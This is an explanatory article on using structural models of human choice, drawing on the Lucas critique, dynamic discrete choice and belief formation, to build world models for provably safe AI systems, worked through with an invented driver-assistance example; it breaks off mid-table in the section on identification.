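# Structural Models of Human Choice in a Verified World Model: Building, Testing and Using Them

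## Why a model fitted to past behaviour can fail when the AI system changes

A structural model of human choice predicts how people will behave from a mathematical description of what they want, what they believe and what limits them. Economists developed such models to forecast how households and firms would respond to taxes or interest rates that no government had yet tried. Some AI safety researchers now face a similar problem. They hope to prove, before anyone switches an AI system on, that it will stay within set limits. Such a proof starts from a description of the system's surroundings, which usually include people, who may drive, shop or work differently once the system is there.

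The easiest way to include people in a world model is to use records of what they did before. A person's *decision rule* maps the situation they face to their action, or to the probability of each action. With enough records, an analyst can estimate this rule and assume it will continue to hold, which gives a *fitted decision rule*. But the records date from a time when the AI system behaved differently or did not exist. An *AI policy* is the rule that determines what an AI system displays, recommends, decides or refuses in each situation. The analyst has observed people under one AI policy and wants to know what they will do under another.

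### A proof that holds relative to a model

Guaranteed safe AI is the research programme that makes this question pressing. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines it by three components. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world outside it. The *safety specification* is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* uses the world model to check the system against the specification and produces a quantitative guarantee. At best, the guarantee is a formal proof that the system will always satisfy the specification. Otherwise, it may be an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges as the verifier gets more computing power.

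Dalrymple and colleagues offer this as an alternative to relying on tests, partly because test results can stop holding when people change their behaviour. Suppose an autonomous vehicle covers a million miles without its test driver having to step in. One may conclude that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, as long as it keeps operating in the same conditions. But other drivers may get used to autonomous vehicles and start to drive more aggressively around them, and then the conclusion may no longer hold.

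A proof has the same problem. The verifier establishes that the system satisfies the specification *with respect to the world model*. If the drivers in the world model behave as drivers did last year, the proof covers only that behaviour, and it can be valid while the roads get worse. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition rules this out in principle, since the world model should cover all potential future effects of the system and its environment that bear on the specification, and should err on the side of covering too much where feasible. People's adaptation to the system is one of those effects, but it is difficult to describe.

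Some specifications avoid the difficulty because they concern only the system's inputs and outputs. A verifier can check "The software sounds a warning within half a second of detecting an obstacle" without any theory of drivers. But if a human is steering, "The car does not hit the obstacle" depends on whether that human was looking at the road, so the world model has to include something about when humans look at the road. Most harms that people care about depend on human behaviour in this way, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues expect that world models will often have to include it.

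"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" expresses doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence. It suggests giving the verifier a set of possible behaviours for each person and requiring the specification to hold for all of them. This is cautious, but the wider the set, the fewer properties anyone can prove. If the set includes drivers who never look at the road, most specifications about driving will fail. The modeller therefore needs a reason to leave some behaviours out, and the obvious one is that they have been rare in the past. Economists relied on past frequency for decades, until Robert Lucas explained in 1976 why forecasts based on it can fail when a policy changes.

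### Lucas's argument

Economists at that time evaluated government policy with large statistical models made up of equations for consumption, investment, wages and prices. They estimated the coefficients from post-war data. To judge a proposal, they entered the new tax rate or rate of monetary growth, kept the coefficients the same, and read off the result. Used this way, the models implied that a country could have permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. In his 1976 paper *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Robert Lucas argued that this procedure was unsound even if the models forecast well. Economists now call his argument the *Lucas critique*.

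1. The equations of such a model summarise decision rules: how much households spend at a given income, how much firms invest at given prices.
2. A decision rule is the solution to a problem that somebody faces. The household is trying to do as well as it can over time, given what it expects to earn and pay.
3. The problem includes the government's policy, because future taxes, subsidies and prices are among the things the household has to form a view about.
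4. A new policy therefore changes the problem, and a changed problem generally has a different solution. The coefficients estimated under the old policy describe the old solution.

In Lucas's notation the standard model is y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t)). The economy's next state, y(t+1), depends on its present state y(t), the variables x(t) that the government sets, random shocks ε(t), and coefficients θ. Economists evaluated a policy by changing x and holding θ fixed. Lucas replaced θ with θ(λ), where λ stands for the parameters of the rule the government uses to set x. A new policy is a new value of λ, which changes both how x moves and how people respond to any given x.

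His consumption example shows the mechanism with very little machinery. It starts from Milton Friedman's theory that people spend in proportion to their permanent income, meaning the steady income that would be worth as much to them as the uneven stream they actually expect. Write y(t) for income in year t, E for the consumer's forecast, β for a discount factor between 0 and 1 (how much next year counts relative to this one), and k for the share of permanent income that the consumer spends:

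permanent income = (1−β) · [y(t) + β·E y(t+1) + β²·E y(t+2) + …]

consumption = k · permanent income

The consumer still needs a forecast. John Muth had worked out the best one for the case where income is a slowly wandering level plus temporary noise: a weighted average of past incomes, with the weights shrinking by a constant factor μ for each year further back. Lucas assumed that consumers forecast in this way, an instance of *rational expectations*, the assumption that people's beliefs about the future match the probabilities the model itself implies. Substituting the forecast gives a rule that contains nothing except observable incomes:

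consumption = k(1−β)·y(t) + kβ(1−μ) · [y(t) + μ·y(t−1) + μ²·y(t−2) + …]

An econometrician who follows this consumer for decades will find that the equation fits well, apart from random error, and may arrive at it by trial and error without any theory. Suppose the government then announces a permanent supplement of s a year, and the consumer believes the announcement. Permanent income rises by s at once, so spending rises by k·s at once. The fitted equation has no term for the announcement and treats the supplement like any other fluctuation in income, so it forecasts that spending will be higher by k·s·(1−βμⁿ) in year n. With invented values of k = 0.9, β = 0.95, μ = 0.6 and a supplement of $1,000, the consumer spends an extra $900 a year from the first year on, while the equation forecasts an extra $387 in the first year and $592 in the second.

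In that case the gap closes with time, but Lucas showed that fitted rules can also be wrong in the long run. If the supplement grows by a constant percentage each year, the ratio of the forecast to the actual value settles at a level that can be above or below one. If the supplement is random with an average of zero, the equation predicts average consumption correctly but permanently mispredicts its variability.

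The fitted equation fails because μ, which looks like a trait of the consumer, depends on how long changes in income tended to last under the old arrangements. In the theory, k and β describe the consumer's tastes, and the announcement does not change them. A forecaster can work out the new spending from k, β and the government's announcement, but not from the fitted equation alone.

The size of this error depends on the case, and Lucas gave one where it is large. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effect of investment tax credits while implicitly assuming that firms expect any credit to be permanent. But a firm that expects a credit to disappear next year has a strong reason to buy its machines now. Assuming a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year, Lucas calculated that a frequent but always short-lived credit has about seven times the effect of one that firms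 believe is permanent. For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, the factor was about 4.5. He assumed in both cases that firms adjust fully within a year, and thought that a more realistic lag would probably reduce the figures.

Forecasters kept re-estimating their models, and Lucas granted that their short-term forecasts were good and likely to improve. He argued, however, that tracking a drifting θ from quarter to quarter is a different task from predicting where θ will go if the policy changes, so success at tracking is no evidence of ability to evaluate policies. Something similar applies to a developer with an excellent predictor of user behaviour. Accuracy on held-out data from the current AI policy does not carry over to the next one. Refitting after a release gives the right numbers only once people have already responded, but a safety proof needs those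 numbers before the release.

Lucas made his argument for people who decide optimally, but it requires only that what people do depends in part on what they expect to happen. Inattention does weaken the argument. If people fail to notice a change, or notice it slowly, a model of their old behaviour may stay accurate for a while, and Lucas accepted that adaptation is slow in most cases. He also saw a limit to his own remedy, because people's responses become predictable only when they and the forecaster share a view of the policy. The forecaster can therefore hope to evaluate rules that are announced and understood, but can say little about a series of unexplained decisions. By the same logic, a developer who publishes what an update does has a better chance of modelling the response than one who changes the system silently.

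### Earlier versions, and the standard remedy

Lucas claimed little originality, crediting Frank Knight, Muth and Friedman and noting that founders of econometrics such as Jacob Marschak and Jan Tinbergen had anticipated most of his criticisms. In *DSGE Models and the Lucas Critique*, the historian of economics Francesco Sergi traces the complaint to 1938, when Ragnar Frisch objected that the relations in Tinbergen's model for the League of Nations were not "autonomous", because they would change if policy changed.

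In 1944, Trygve Haavelmo called a relation more autonomous the more ways the world could change without upsetting it. His example was a car. Speed tests on a flat, dry road could establish a very accurate relation between the position of the gas pedal and the car's top speed. This relation would be good enough for driving at a prescribed speed, but it would break down if any working part changed, while the laws of friction and thermodynamics would still hold. Haavelmo gave no mechanical procedure for finding autonomous relations and called the search for them an art. Marschak applied the idea to evaluating government policy in 1953, and Leonid Hurwicz later made explicit that a relation is structural only relative to a stated class of changes. This matters for AI because a model of drivers that still holds after a car gets a new warning sound may fail when the car steers itself.

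Much of this work came from the Cowles Commission, a research group that combined mathematics and economics. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, credits it with the idea of policy invariance. He calls a relationship *policy-invariant* when the policy can change the causes that enter it without changing the relationship itself. In the printed discussion of the *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, one speaker expressed the same idea using two probability laws, one for the past and one for the future under a new economic regime. On this account, the two laws may share a parameter even though the average of one variable given another would differ between them. For an AI system, a policy-invariant parameter is one that keeps its value when the AI policy changes.

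The standard remedy is to specify and estimate people's preferences, beliefs and constraints, then derive a new decision rule for each policy rather than reuse an estimated one. A model built this way is called a *structural model*. Its preferences are supposed to be policy-invariant, while beliefs and constraints change in ways the modeller can work out from the new policy. Sergi gives the example of the share of current income that people spend, which early models treated as a constant. For Lucas, that share depends on how people value future consumption, among other things, and a structural model would instead treat the discount factor as constant.

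A parameter can be called structural and still change. Lucas himself wrote with Thomas Sargent in 1979 that whether a particular model is structural is an empirical question, and Heckman judged the record of the structural approach to be "at best, mixed", with few parameters that stayed constant. Structural modelling assumes that preferences stay constant, rather than behaviour. That assumption is more plausible, but the modeller still has to test it.

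### A driver and a software update

An example with invented numbers shows why this failure matters for a safety proof. A driver uses driver-assistance software and chooses each minute whether to watch the road or look away. At the start of each minute, the driver is either *aware* of the surrounding traffic or *out of touch* with it. Watching leaves the driver aware the next minute, and looking away leaves the driver out of touch. Records of many such drivers show that they watch in 80% of the minutes they begin aware and 50% of the minutes they begin out of touch. These two percentages are the fitted decision rule.

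They determine how often drivers watch overall. Let W be the long-run share of minutes spent watching. Because a driver is aware exactly when he or she watched the minute before, W is also the share of minutes that begin aware, so

W = 0.8·W + 0.5·(1−W)

which gives W = 0.5/0.7, or 71.4%.

The developer now plans an update. The new software reads hazards aloud, so that a driver who looked away is still aware the next minute half the time. The share of minutes that begin aware becomes W + 0.5·(1−W). If drivers still watch 80% of the time when aware and 50% when out of touch, the same reasoning gives

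W = (0.8 + 0.5) / (2 + 0.5 − 0.8) = 1.3/1.7

or 76.5%. On this forecast the update makes drivers more attentive. It leaves them aware more often, and aware drivers watch more.

| | Old software | New software, fitted rule held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Aware next minute after watching | 100% | 100% |
| Aware next minute after looking away | 0% | 50% |
| Watches when aware | 80% (observed) | 80% (assumed) |
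| Watches when out of touch | 50% (observed) | 50% (assumed) |
| Share of minutes aware | 71.4% | 88.2% |
| Share of minutes watching | 71.4% | 76.5% |

The developer's engineers can measure how the spoken warnings affect awareness, but the two entries marked "assumed" are doubtful. Under the old software, a driver who looked away was certain to be unaware a minute later, and avoiding that was one reason to watch. Under the new software, looking away carries only half that risk. Drivers who understand this have less to gain from watching, and some of them will look at their phones instead. Like μ in the consumption example, the 80% and the 50% seem to describe the driver but depend on the software the driver had. Predicting how far they will fall requires a model of what drivers want and expect.

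A small drop in how often aware drivers watch the road would be enough to change the result. Suppose the specification requires drivers to watch the road in at least 75% of minutes. A verifier that uses the fitted rule in its world model would pass the new software, because the rule predicts 76.5%. If drivers watch 78% of the time when aware instead of 80%, and nothing else changes, the true figure is 74.4% and the software fails the specification. If they watch 75% of the time when aware, overall watching returns to 71.4% and the forecast improvement disappears.

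The fitted rule might still hold. Drivers may not notice what the warnings do for them, or may keep their old habits, and the forecast could well be close in the first week after the update. Dalrymple and colleagues worried that people would drive aggressively once they had grown used to the vehicles. Either way, the 76.5% is a *counterfactual*, a prediction of behaviour under an arrangement nobody has tried, and all the minutes behind the 80% and the 50% come from cars without the new software.

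## Writing down preferences, beliefs and constraints as a decision problem

The 76.5% forecast rested on two percentages that may change with the software, and an analyst needs a structural model of the driver to work out by how much. For repeated choices, economists usually build a *dynamic discrete choice model*, in which a person picks one of a few actions in each period and today's action affects tomorrow's situation. In 1987 John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's model of one-off choices to repeated ones. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys later models together with inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. Both fields model the person as solving a *Markov decision process*, a decision problem with states, actions, transition probabilities, payoffs and a discount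 factor. The *transition probabilities* are the chances of each next state, given the present state and action.

Building such a model to predict the response to a new AI policy takes five steps.

1. List the states a person can be in, the actions open to them and the constraints on those actions.
2. Write down the payoff of each action in each state, and add to each action a shock that the person sees and the analyst does not.
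3. Write the transition probabilities with the AI policy as an explicit input.
4. State what the person believes about the AI policy and its effects.
5. Solve for the *choice probabilities*, meaning the probability that a person in a given observed state takes a given action.

### States, payoffs and shocks

The state has to contain everything about the present that affects payoffs or the future, because the model keeps no other record of the past. The driver example has two states, aware and out of touch, and two actions, watching and looking away. A constraint would shorten the list of actions, for example if the software disabled the phone while the car was moving.

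The states also have to keep their meaning when the AI policy changes. Under the old software, an aware driver is one who has just been watching the road, but under the new software, an aware driver may have been looking at a phone and heard "cyclist ahead". The example puts both drivers in the same state. If drivers who have only heard about the traffic behave differently from drivers who have seen it, the model needs a third state.

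For the payoffs, looking away pays 0 in both states. Watching pays 0.562 when the driver is aware and −0.825 when the driver is out of touch, on the idea that following traffic is mildly satisfying but picking up the thread again takes effort. These are payoffs for the current minute only, so they leave out what watching does for the minutes that follow. They reproduce the observed 80% and 50%, though other payoffs would fit the same records equally well. Where actions have measurable consequences, such as a fee or a delay, analysts usually build the payoff from known amounts x and weights θ that express the person's tastes:

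r(s,a) = θ₁·x₁(s,a) + θ₂·x₂(s,a) + …

Here r(s,a) is the payoff of action a in state s.

If that were all, the model would have one best action in each state, and every aware driver would do the same thing. In the records, however, 80% watch and 20% do not. Economists therefore add a shock ε(a) to the payoff of each action, representing whatever the driver knows and the records omit, such as a buzzing phone or a child in the back seat. The driver picks the action with the higher payoff, shock included, so the choice looks random only to the analyst, who cannot see the shocks.

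Two assumptions about the shocks keep the mathematics manageable. The shocks follow a type 1 extreme value (Gumbel) distribution, which resembles a bell curve with a longer right-hand tail, and, given the state, they are independent from one period to the next. Rawat and Rust describe both assumptions as restrictive and adopted largely to save computation. The second is doubtful for drivers, because a phone call that tempts someone to look away in one minute will probably continue into the next.

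### Where the AI policy enters

An AI policy affects the next state through what the system outputs. Write g(o|s,a) for the probability that the system produces output o when the person is in state s and takes action a. Then the chance of moving to the next state s′ is

p(s′|s,a) = Σ g(o|s,a) · p(s′|s,a,o)

where the sum runs over the possible outputs. The first factor is the AI policy, and the second is the effect of a given output on the person's situation. Suppose the new software speaks in 62.5% of the minutes in which a driver looks away, and each announcement keeps the driver aware 80% of the time. The product is the 50% of the running example. If a later version spoke in every such minute, the analyst could replace 62.5% with 100% and get 80%, without collecting new data on drivers, provided that more frequent announcements work equally well.

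The rest of the model divides into parts that may change with the AI policy and parts that the modeller holds fixed.

| Part of the model | Treatment when the AI policy changes |
|---|---|
| Options open to the person | May change; the developer knows how |
| Information the person receives | May change; the developer knows what the system displays |
| Known amounts in the payoffs (fees, delays) | May change by measurable amounts |
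| Transition probabilities | May change through the system's outputs |
| Beliefs | May change, by a rule that the modeller has to state |
| Tastes (the weights θ) | Assumed fixed |
| Discount factor | Assumed fixed |
| Distribution of the shocks | Assumed fixed |

The last three rows are the candidates for policy-invariant parameters. An AI system might also change people's tastes, which needs a separate test. The driver example assumes that the payoffs of 0.562 and −0.825 stay the same under the new software. This assumption could be wrong, because spoken warnings might make it easier for a driver to pick up the thread again, which would raise the −0.825.

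### From payoffs to choice probabilities

Three equations turn these ingredients into behaviour:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β · Σ p̂(s′|s,a) · V(s′)

V(s) = σ · log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/σ)

P(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/σ)

The first sum runs over next states s′, the second over actions a, and the third over actions b. The symbols have these meanings:

- r(s,a) is the payoff in the current period, without the shock.
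- β is the discount factor.
- p̂(s′|s,a) is the chance that the person *believes* they have of reaching s′. The hat distinguishes it from the actual chance p(s′|s,a).
- V(s) is the value of arriving in state s, before the person knows that period's shocks.
- Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a now and choosing well afterwards, leaving out the current shock.
- σ is the scale of the shocks. With a tiny σ the person nearly always takes the action with the highest Q; with a huge one they choose almost evenly.
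- P(a|s) is the choice probability.

The first two equations are the *Bellman equation*. In this version, the shocks smooth the usual maximum over actions. The third is the *logit formula*. With two actions and σ = 1, the choice probabilities depend only on the difference between the two Q values. A difference of 0 gives each action a 50% probability, and a difference of 1.386 gives the action with the higher Q value an 80% probability.

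The logarithm and exponentials come from the Gumbel distribution, as *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) shows step by step. The person chooses the action with the largest sum Q(s,a) + ε(a). The probability that the largest of several independent quantities is below some number x is the product of the probabilities that each is below x. Multiplying the cumulative distribution functions of Gumbel variables with equal scale gives another Gumbel distribution function, so the largest sum also has a Gumbel distribution. Its mean is V(s) if the shocks average zero. A similar calculation gives the probability that the person chooses a particular action, which is the logit formula. Normally distributed shocks yield no such formulas, so the analyst has to approximate.

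Machine learning researchers derive the same equations without hidden shocks, using a *maximum-entropy* formulation. In it, the person receives a bonus each period for behaving unpredictably. The bonus equals σ times the entropy of their choice probabilities, −Σ P(a|s)·log P(a|s), which is largest when all actions are equally likely. Maximising payoffs plus this bonus gives the same V and P, and Kang proves that one cannot distinguish the two formulations from any record of states and actions.

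They explain the randomness differently. In the economists' account it reflects circumstances missing from the data, and the entropy term is the average benefit the person gets from responding to them. In the other, the person likes randomising for its own sake, and Rawat and Rust see no clear economic reason why anyone would. They mention a third reading for one-off choices, due to Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay, in which entropy measures how hard it is to find out about the options. The difference could matter when the AI policy changes. If σ reflects how hard it is to get information, software that makes this easier may change σ, and the last row of the table above would no longer be reliable.

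### Solving the driver example

Set the discount factor to 0.9 and the scale of the shocks to 1, and suppose for now that drivers know how the software affects their awareness. Under the old software, watching leads to being aware and looking away leads to being out of touch, so

Q(aware, watch) = 0.562 + 0.9·V(aware)

Q(out of touch, watch) = −0.825 + 0.9·V(aware)

Q(either state, look away) = 0 + 0.9·V(out of touch)

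Only one unknown matters for the choice, namely D = V(aware) − V(out of touch), the value of starting a minute aware. The gap in Q between watching and looking away is 0.562 + 0.9·D for an aware driver and −0.825 + 0.9·D for one who is out of touch. The value V(s) equals Q(s, look away) plus log(1 + exp(gap)), and Q for looking away is the same in both states. Subtracting one V from the other therefore leaves

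D = log(1 + exp(0.562 + 0.9·D)) − log(1 + exp(−0.825 + 0.9·D))

The solution is D = 0.917. The gaps are then 1.387 and 0.000, and the logit formula returns 80% and 50%, as in the records.

Under the new software a driver who looks away is still aware half the time, so Q for looking away becomes 0.9·(0.5·V(aware) + 0.5·V(out of touch)). Watching now secures only half of D, and the equation becomes

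D = log(1 + exp(0.562 + 0.45·D)) − log(1 + exp(−0.825 + 0.45·D))

If we start from the old value of 0.917 and keep putting each answer back into the right-hand side, we get 0.787, 0.767, 0.765 and then 0.764, where the value settles. Kang shows that repeated substitution in the full Bellman equation always converges to a single solution, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most β.

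With D = 0.764, the gaps are 0.906 for an aware driver and −0.481 for one who is out of touch. The logit formula gives

watches when aware = 1/(1 + exp(−0.906)) = 71.2%

watches when out of touch = 1/(1 + exp(0.481)) = 38.2%

The future benefit of watching has dropped from 0.9 × 0.917 = 0.825 to 0.45 × 0.764 = 0.344. Most of the drop occurs because the warnings do half of what watching does. The rest occurs because awareness is worth less now that a driver who loses it can regain it more easily.

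The long-run share of minutes spent watching follows from the same formula as before, with the new percentages in place of the old:

W = (0.712 + 0.382) / (2 + 0.382 − 0.712) = 1.094/1.670

or 65.5%. The fitted rule forecast a rise from 71.4% to 76.5%, whereas the structural model predicts a fall, and the software misses the requirement of 75% by a wide margin. Drivers do start more of their minutes aware, 82.8% compared with 71.4%. Whether the update makes the roads safer therefore depends on what a spoken warning is worth compared with a pair of eyes on the road, which this specification does not cover.

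### What people believe about an AI policy they cannot read

In that calculation the driver knows that the warnings work half the time, but real drivers may not. The AI policy is often a neural network with millions or billions of numerical weights, and even its developers cannot tell from the weights what it will do in a given situation. Users form a rough idea of how it behaves from release notes, experience and what other people tell them.

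The model allows for this, because p̂ need not equal p. In *Mean Field Games without Rational Expectations*, Moll and Ryzhik (2025) work through a problem of this kind for a single decision maker, who chooses the best action given the perceived transition probabilities, while the state moves according to the actual ones. They stress that this person is still rational in the economist's sense of maximising an objective, and only the beliefs are wrong. The driver's belief is a single number for how often the warnings will make up for looking away. The table shows the model's solution for four values of this belief, with the actual figure at 50% throughout.

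| Driver believes the warnings work | Watches when aware | Watches when out of touch | Share of all minutes watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 80.0% | 50.0% | 76.5% |
| 25% of the time | 75.5% | 43.5% | 70.8% |
| 50% of the time (correct) | 71.2% | 38.2% | 65.5% |
| Always | 63.7% | 30.5% | 56.5% |

The first row is the fitted rule's forecast. In this example, holding that rule fixed amounts to assuming that drivers never notice what the update does for them. The forecast no longer holds if they notice even a little, because watching falls below 75% once they believe the warnings work about 7% of the time. The bottom row may be more worrying, because a driver who overrates the software watches much less than one who understands it. The modeller's choice of belief changes the answer by 20 percentage points, so it needs justification.

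Most economists would choose the third row, rational expectations. The model supplies the beliefs, so nobody has to measure them and the modeller has no free belief parameters to adjust. The beliefs also change automatically when the policy changes, as the Lucas critique requires. Lucas and Edward Prescott argued in 1971 that fixed forecasting rules imply errors that persist, cost the forecasters money and are easy to correct. Rational expectations also lets an analyst estimate transition probabilities from records and use them as the person's beliefs, although Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption.

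Moll (2025), in *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, argues that rational expectations are not believable in an important class of models, those with many different households. Interest rates in these models depend on how wealth is spread across all households. A family with rational expectations that wants to forecast mortgage rates would have to forecast that entire distribution, which depends in turn on everyone else's saving decisions. Mathematicians call the resulting equation the "Monster equation", and it is hard to solve even with the best available algorithms. Moll finds it implausible that households solve it. He also cites Charles Manski's point that a person trying to learn a probability distribution has the same difficulties as an economist with limited data, and economists often fail.

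Moll objects to assuming rational expectations about prices that emerge from the interaction of many people. He keeps the assumption for simpler things, such as a household's own income, and accepts that, however unrealistic, it has worked well in models with a single representative household. The driver example is easy by this standard, because the driver has to learn one probability and gets evidence about it every day. A navigation app that routes each driver away from the others is much closer to Moll's case. To forecast the travel time on a suggested route, a driver would have to forecast where everyone else is and how the app will redirect them. Software that adapts to its user's history poses a similar problem, because its next output depends on stored records that the user cannot see.

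A modeller who drops rational expectations has infinitely many other assumptions about beliefs to choose from. Moll proposes three criteria for narrowing the choice. The beliefs should make the person's problem easier to solve, agree with the evidence on what people expect, and depend on how the modelled world behaves. Under the last criterion, beliefs should end up close to the truth in a stable and familiar setting. In an unfamiliar one they may be further off, but they must still respond when the policy changes.

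**Learning from experience.** A person who learns can satisfy most of these criteria. In Moll and Ryzhik's version, people do the best they can given their current beliefs and revise those beliefs as new information arrives. Suppose a driver remembers 1,000 minutes of looking away under the old software, all of which ended out of touch, and estimates the effect of the warnings by the share of all remembered minutes that ended with the driver aware. After 160 such minutes with the new software, about eleven hours of driving, this share averages about 7%, and watching has fallen below 75%. The share reaches 25% after 1,000 minutes and 45% after 9,000. A short trial of the software would catch only the start of the decline in watching.

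But the modeller now has to estimate where people's beliefs start and how fast they change. People modelled as learning only from experience also ignore announcements, unlike Lucas's consumer, who responded to one at once. And people learn little about rare events from experience. If the software fails to mention one hazard in ten thousand, most drivers will have formed a firm opinion of the software before they first encounter an omission.

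People can also use **limited-depth reasoning**, thinking only a few steps ahead. In a game that Rosemarie Nagel studied in 1995, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects random guesses picks 33. One who expects everybody to reason that way picks 22, and unlimited reasoning leads to 0. First guesses tended to cluster around the early steps, and later guesses tended to be lower. Moll cites these experiments as evidence that beliefs are further from rational ones in new situations than in familiar ones, and a software release is a new situation.

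This kind of reasoning matters when people affect each other. A driver who reads about the update may conclude that it is now safer to glance at the phone, while assuming that everybody else will drive as before. Someone who thinks one step further expects other drivers to relax too, and so expects a more dangerous road. Unlike pure learners, both respond on the day of the announcement, and neither has to solve a Monster equation. The main weakness is that the number of steps varies between people and grows with practice, and guessing games are limited evidence for how drivers think. Xavier Gabaix's *cognitive discounting* avoids counting steps by moving beliefs only part of the way from a default to the rational forecast. Moving them halfway would put the driver in the second row of the table. Moll objects that its standard form still assumes somebody can compute the rational forecast, so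 it does not help when computing that forecast was the problem.

The remaining option is to measure beliefs by survey. *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle* (Cai, 2025) replaced households' expectations of income and interest rates in standard models of household spending with average survey forecasts. Models with differing households then reproduced the slow response of consumer spending to economic shocks, without the habits and other frictions that economists usually add. The forecasts also had a consistent bias, because forecasters expected the latest level of income to last and so underreacted to a shock at first and overreacted later. Where payoffs are obvious, analysts can infer beliefs without asking. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win the game and inferred from the direction of their serves how likely they thought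 each serve was to succeed, but few uses of AI systems have a payoff as clear as winning a game.

Moll notes that survey answers are noisy and differ enormously from person to person, whereas under rational expectations everybody believes the same thing. An average can hide this variety. If half the drivers think the warnings never work and half think they always do, the average belief is a correct 50%, and drivers watch 66.5% of the time on average, close to the 65.5% of well-informed drivers. But half of them watch only 56.5% of the time.

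Moll's more important warning is that survey beliefs are open to the Lucas critique again if the analyst holds them fixed while changing the policy. Suppose the developer surveys drivers in the last month of the old software, and they correctly report that looking away always leaves them out of touch. If the analyst combines that belief with the new software's transition probabilities, the result is the 76.5% in the first row of the table, even though the model is structural in every other respect.

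Cai ran into the same limit. Survey forecasts were enough to explain past spending, but comparing interest-rate policies required a model of how people form expectations. In Cai's model, people cannot tell temporary shocks from lasting ones and understand only part of how the economy amplifies them. Cai compared two interest-rate rules designed to do equally well under rational expectations. The more gradual rule did worse once people had to learn, so the choice between policies can depend on what the model assumes about beliefs. The developer of the driver software could survey people who have used the new version in a trial. That would measure beliefs about the new version's AI policy, but the next update would need either another trial or a model of how drivers revise their beliefs.

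## Finding out which predictions the data can support

The forecast that drivers will watch the road 65.5% of the time depends on one set of payoffs, and other sets that fit the same records give quite different forecasts for the new software. More records of the same kind would not show which set is right, because these sets would all fit them equally well. Econometricians call a quantity *identified* if unlimited data of the kind observed, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. Payoffs in dynamic discrete choice models are not identified unless the analyst adds assumptions, but some predictions that depend on them are. A modeller therefore has to check whether each prediction is identified.

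### Why the records leave the payoffs open

A model with A actions and X states has A·X payoffs, but the records give only (A−1)·X independent choice probabilities, because the probabilities in each state add up to one. The driver has four payoffs and two observed percentages, so two payoffs remain free.

John Rust proved in 1994 that dynamic discrete choice models are not identified without further restrictions. *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (Magnac and Thesmar, 2002) shows that an analyst who fixes the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks and the payoffs of one *reference action* can recover all the other payoffs uniquely. But any other choice of those three also yields payoffs that fit the data perfectly.

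The recovery takes four steps, shown here with the scale of the shocks set to 1.

1. Rearrange the logit formula into V(s) = Q(s,a) − log P(a|s). This holds for every action in every state.
2. Replace Q(s,a) with the current payoff plus the discounted value of the next state.
3. Write this equation for the reference action in each state. Its payoffs are already fixed, so the only unknowns are the values V, and there are as many equations as unknowns.
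4. Put these values into the equations for the other actions and read off their payoffs.

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, condense the steps into a single relation. With J as the reference action, it reads

r_a = M_a · (r_J − log P_J) + log P_a

M_a = (I − βF_a) · (I − βF_J)⁻¹

Here r_a lists the payoffs of action a in every state, P_a lists its choice probabilities, F_a is its matrix of transition probabilities, and I is the identity matrix. Everything except r_J comes from the records or the assumed discount factor.

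For the driver, take looking away as the reference action. Let x be its payoff when the driver is aware and y its payoff when the driver is out of touch. The relation then becomes

r(aware, watch) = 0.562 + 0.1·x + 0.9·y

r(out of touch, watch) = −0.825 − 0.9·x + 1.9·y

Setting x and y to 0 gives the payoffs used so far. Under these *enjoyment payoffs*, following the traffic is mildly satisfying. Setting x to 0 and y to −1 gives a different account of the same driver. Under these *worry payoffs*, watching is a chore, but looking away without knowing what the traffic is doing is unpleasant, and the driver watches mainly to avoid that.

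| | Enjoyment payoffs | Worry payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Look away when aware | 0 | 0 |
| Look away when out of touch | 0 | −1 |
| Watch when aware | 0.562 | −0.338 |
| Watch when out of touch | −0.825 | −2.725 |
| Extra value of starting a minute aware | 0.92 | 1.92 |
| Watches when aware | 80% | 80% |
| Watches when out of touch | 50% | 50% |

Analysts often set the reference payoffs to zero and call this a normalisation. In a one-off choice it usually is one, because only differences between payoffs matter. In a repeated choice, setting x and y both to zero also means assuming that drivers find looking away equally pleasant in both states.

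Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning found the same ambiguity. Andrew Ng and colleagues showed in 1999 that adding β·Σ p(s′|s,a)·h(s′) − h(s) to the payoffs leaves behaviour unchanged, whatever number h(s) is chosen for each state. With h equal to 9 for aware and 10 for out of touch, this turns the enjoyment payoffs into the worry payoffs. Rawat and Rust point out that the equivalence holds only for the transition probabilities used in the formula. If these change, two payoff functions that produced the same behaviour can produce different behaviour.

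As an extreme case, an analyst can always set the payoff of each action to log P(a|s), the logarithm of its observed probability. For the driver, this means −0.223 for watching and −1.609 for looking away when aware, and −0.693 for both actions when out of touch. These payoffs fit the data perfectly and give every state a value of exactly zero, whatever the transition probabilities are. A driver with these payoffs has no reason to care about the next minute and would not respond to the new software. The structural model therefore reproduces the fitted decision rule and forecasts 76.5%.

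### Patience, beliefs and mistakes

The enjoyment payoffs also depend on a discount factor of 0.9, which nobody measured. Magnac and Thesmar cite Charles Manski's 1993 observation that any dynamic model of this kind has a static counterpart, with a discount factor of zero, that fits the same choices. The table below keeps the payoff of looking away at zero and recomputes the other payoffs for three discount factors. All three versions reproduce the 80% and the 50%.

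| Discount factor per minute | Payoff of watching when aware | Payoff of watching when out of touch | Forecast for the new software |
|---|---|---|---|
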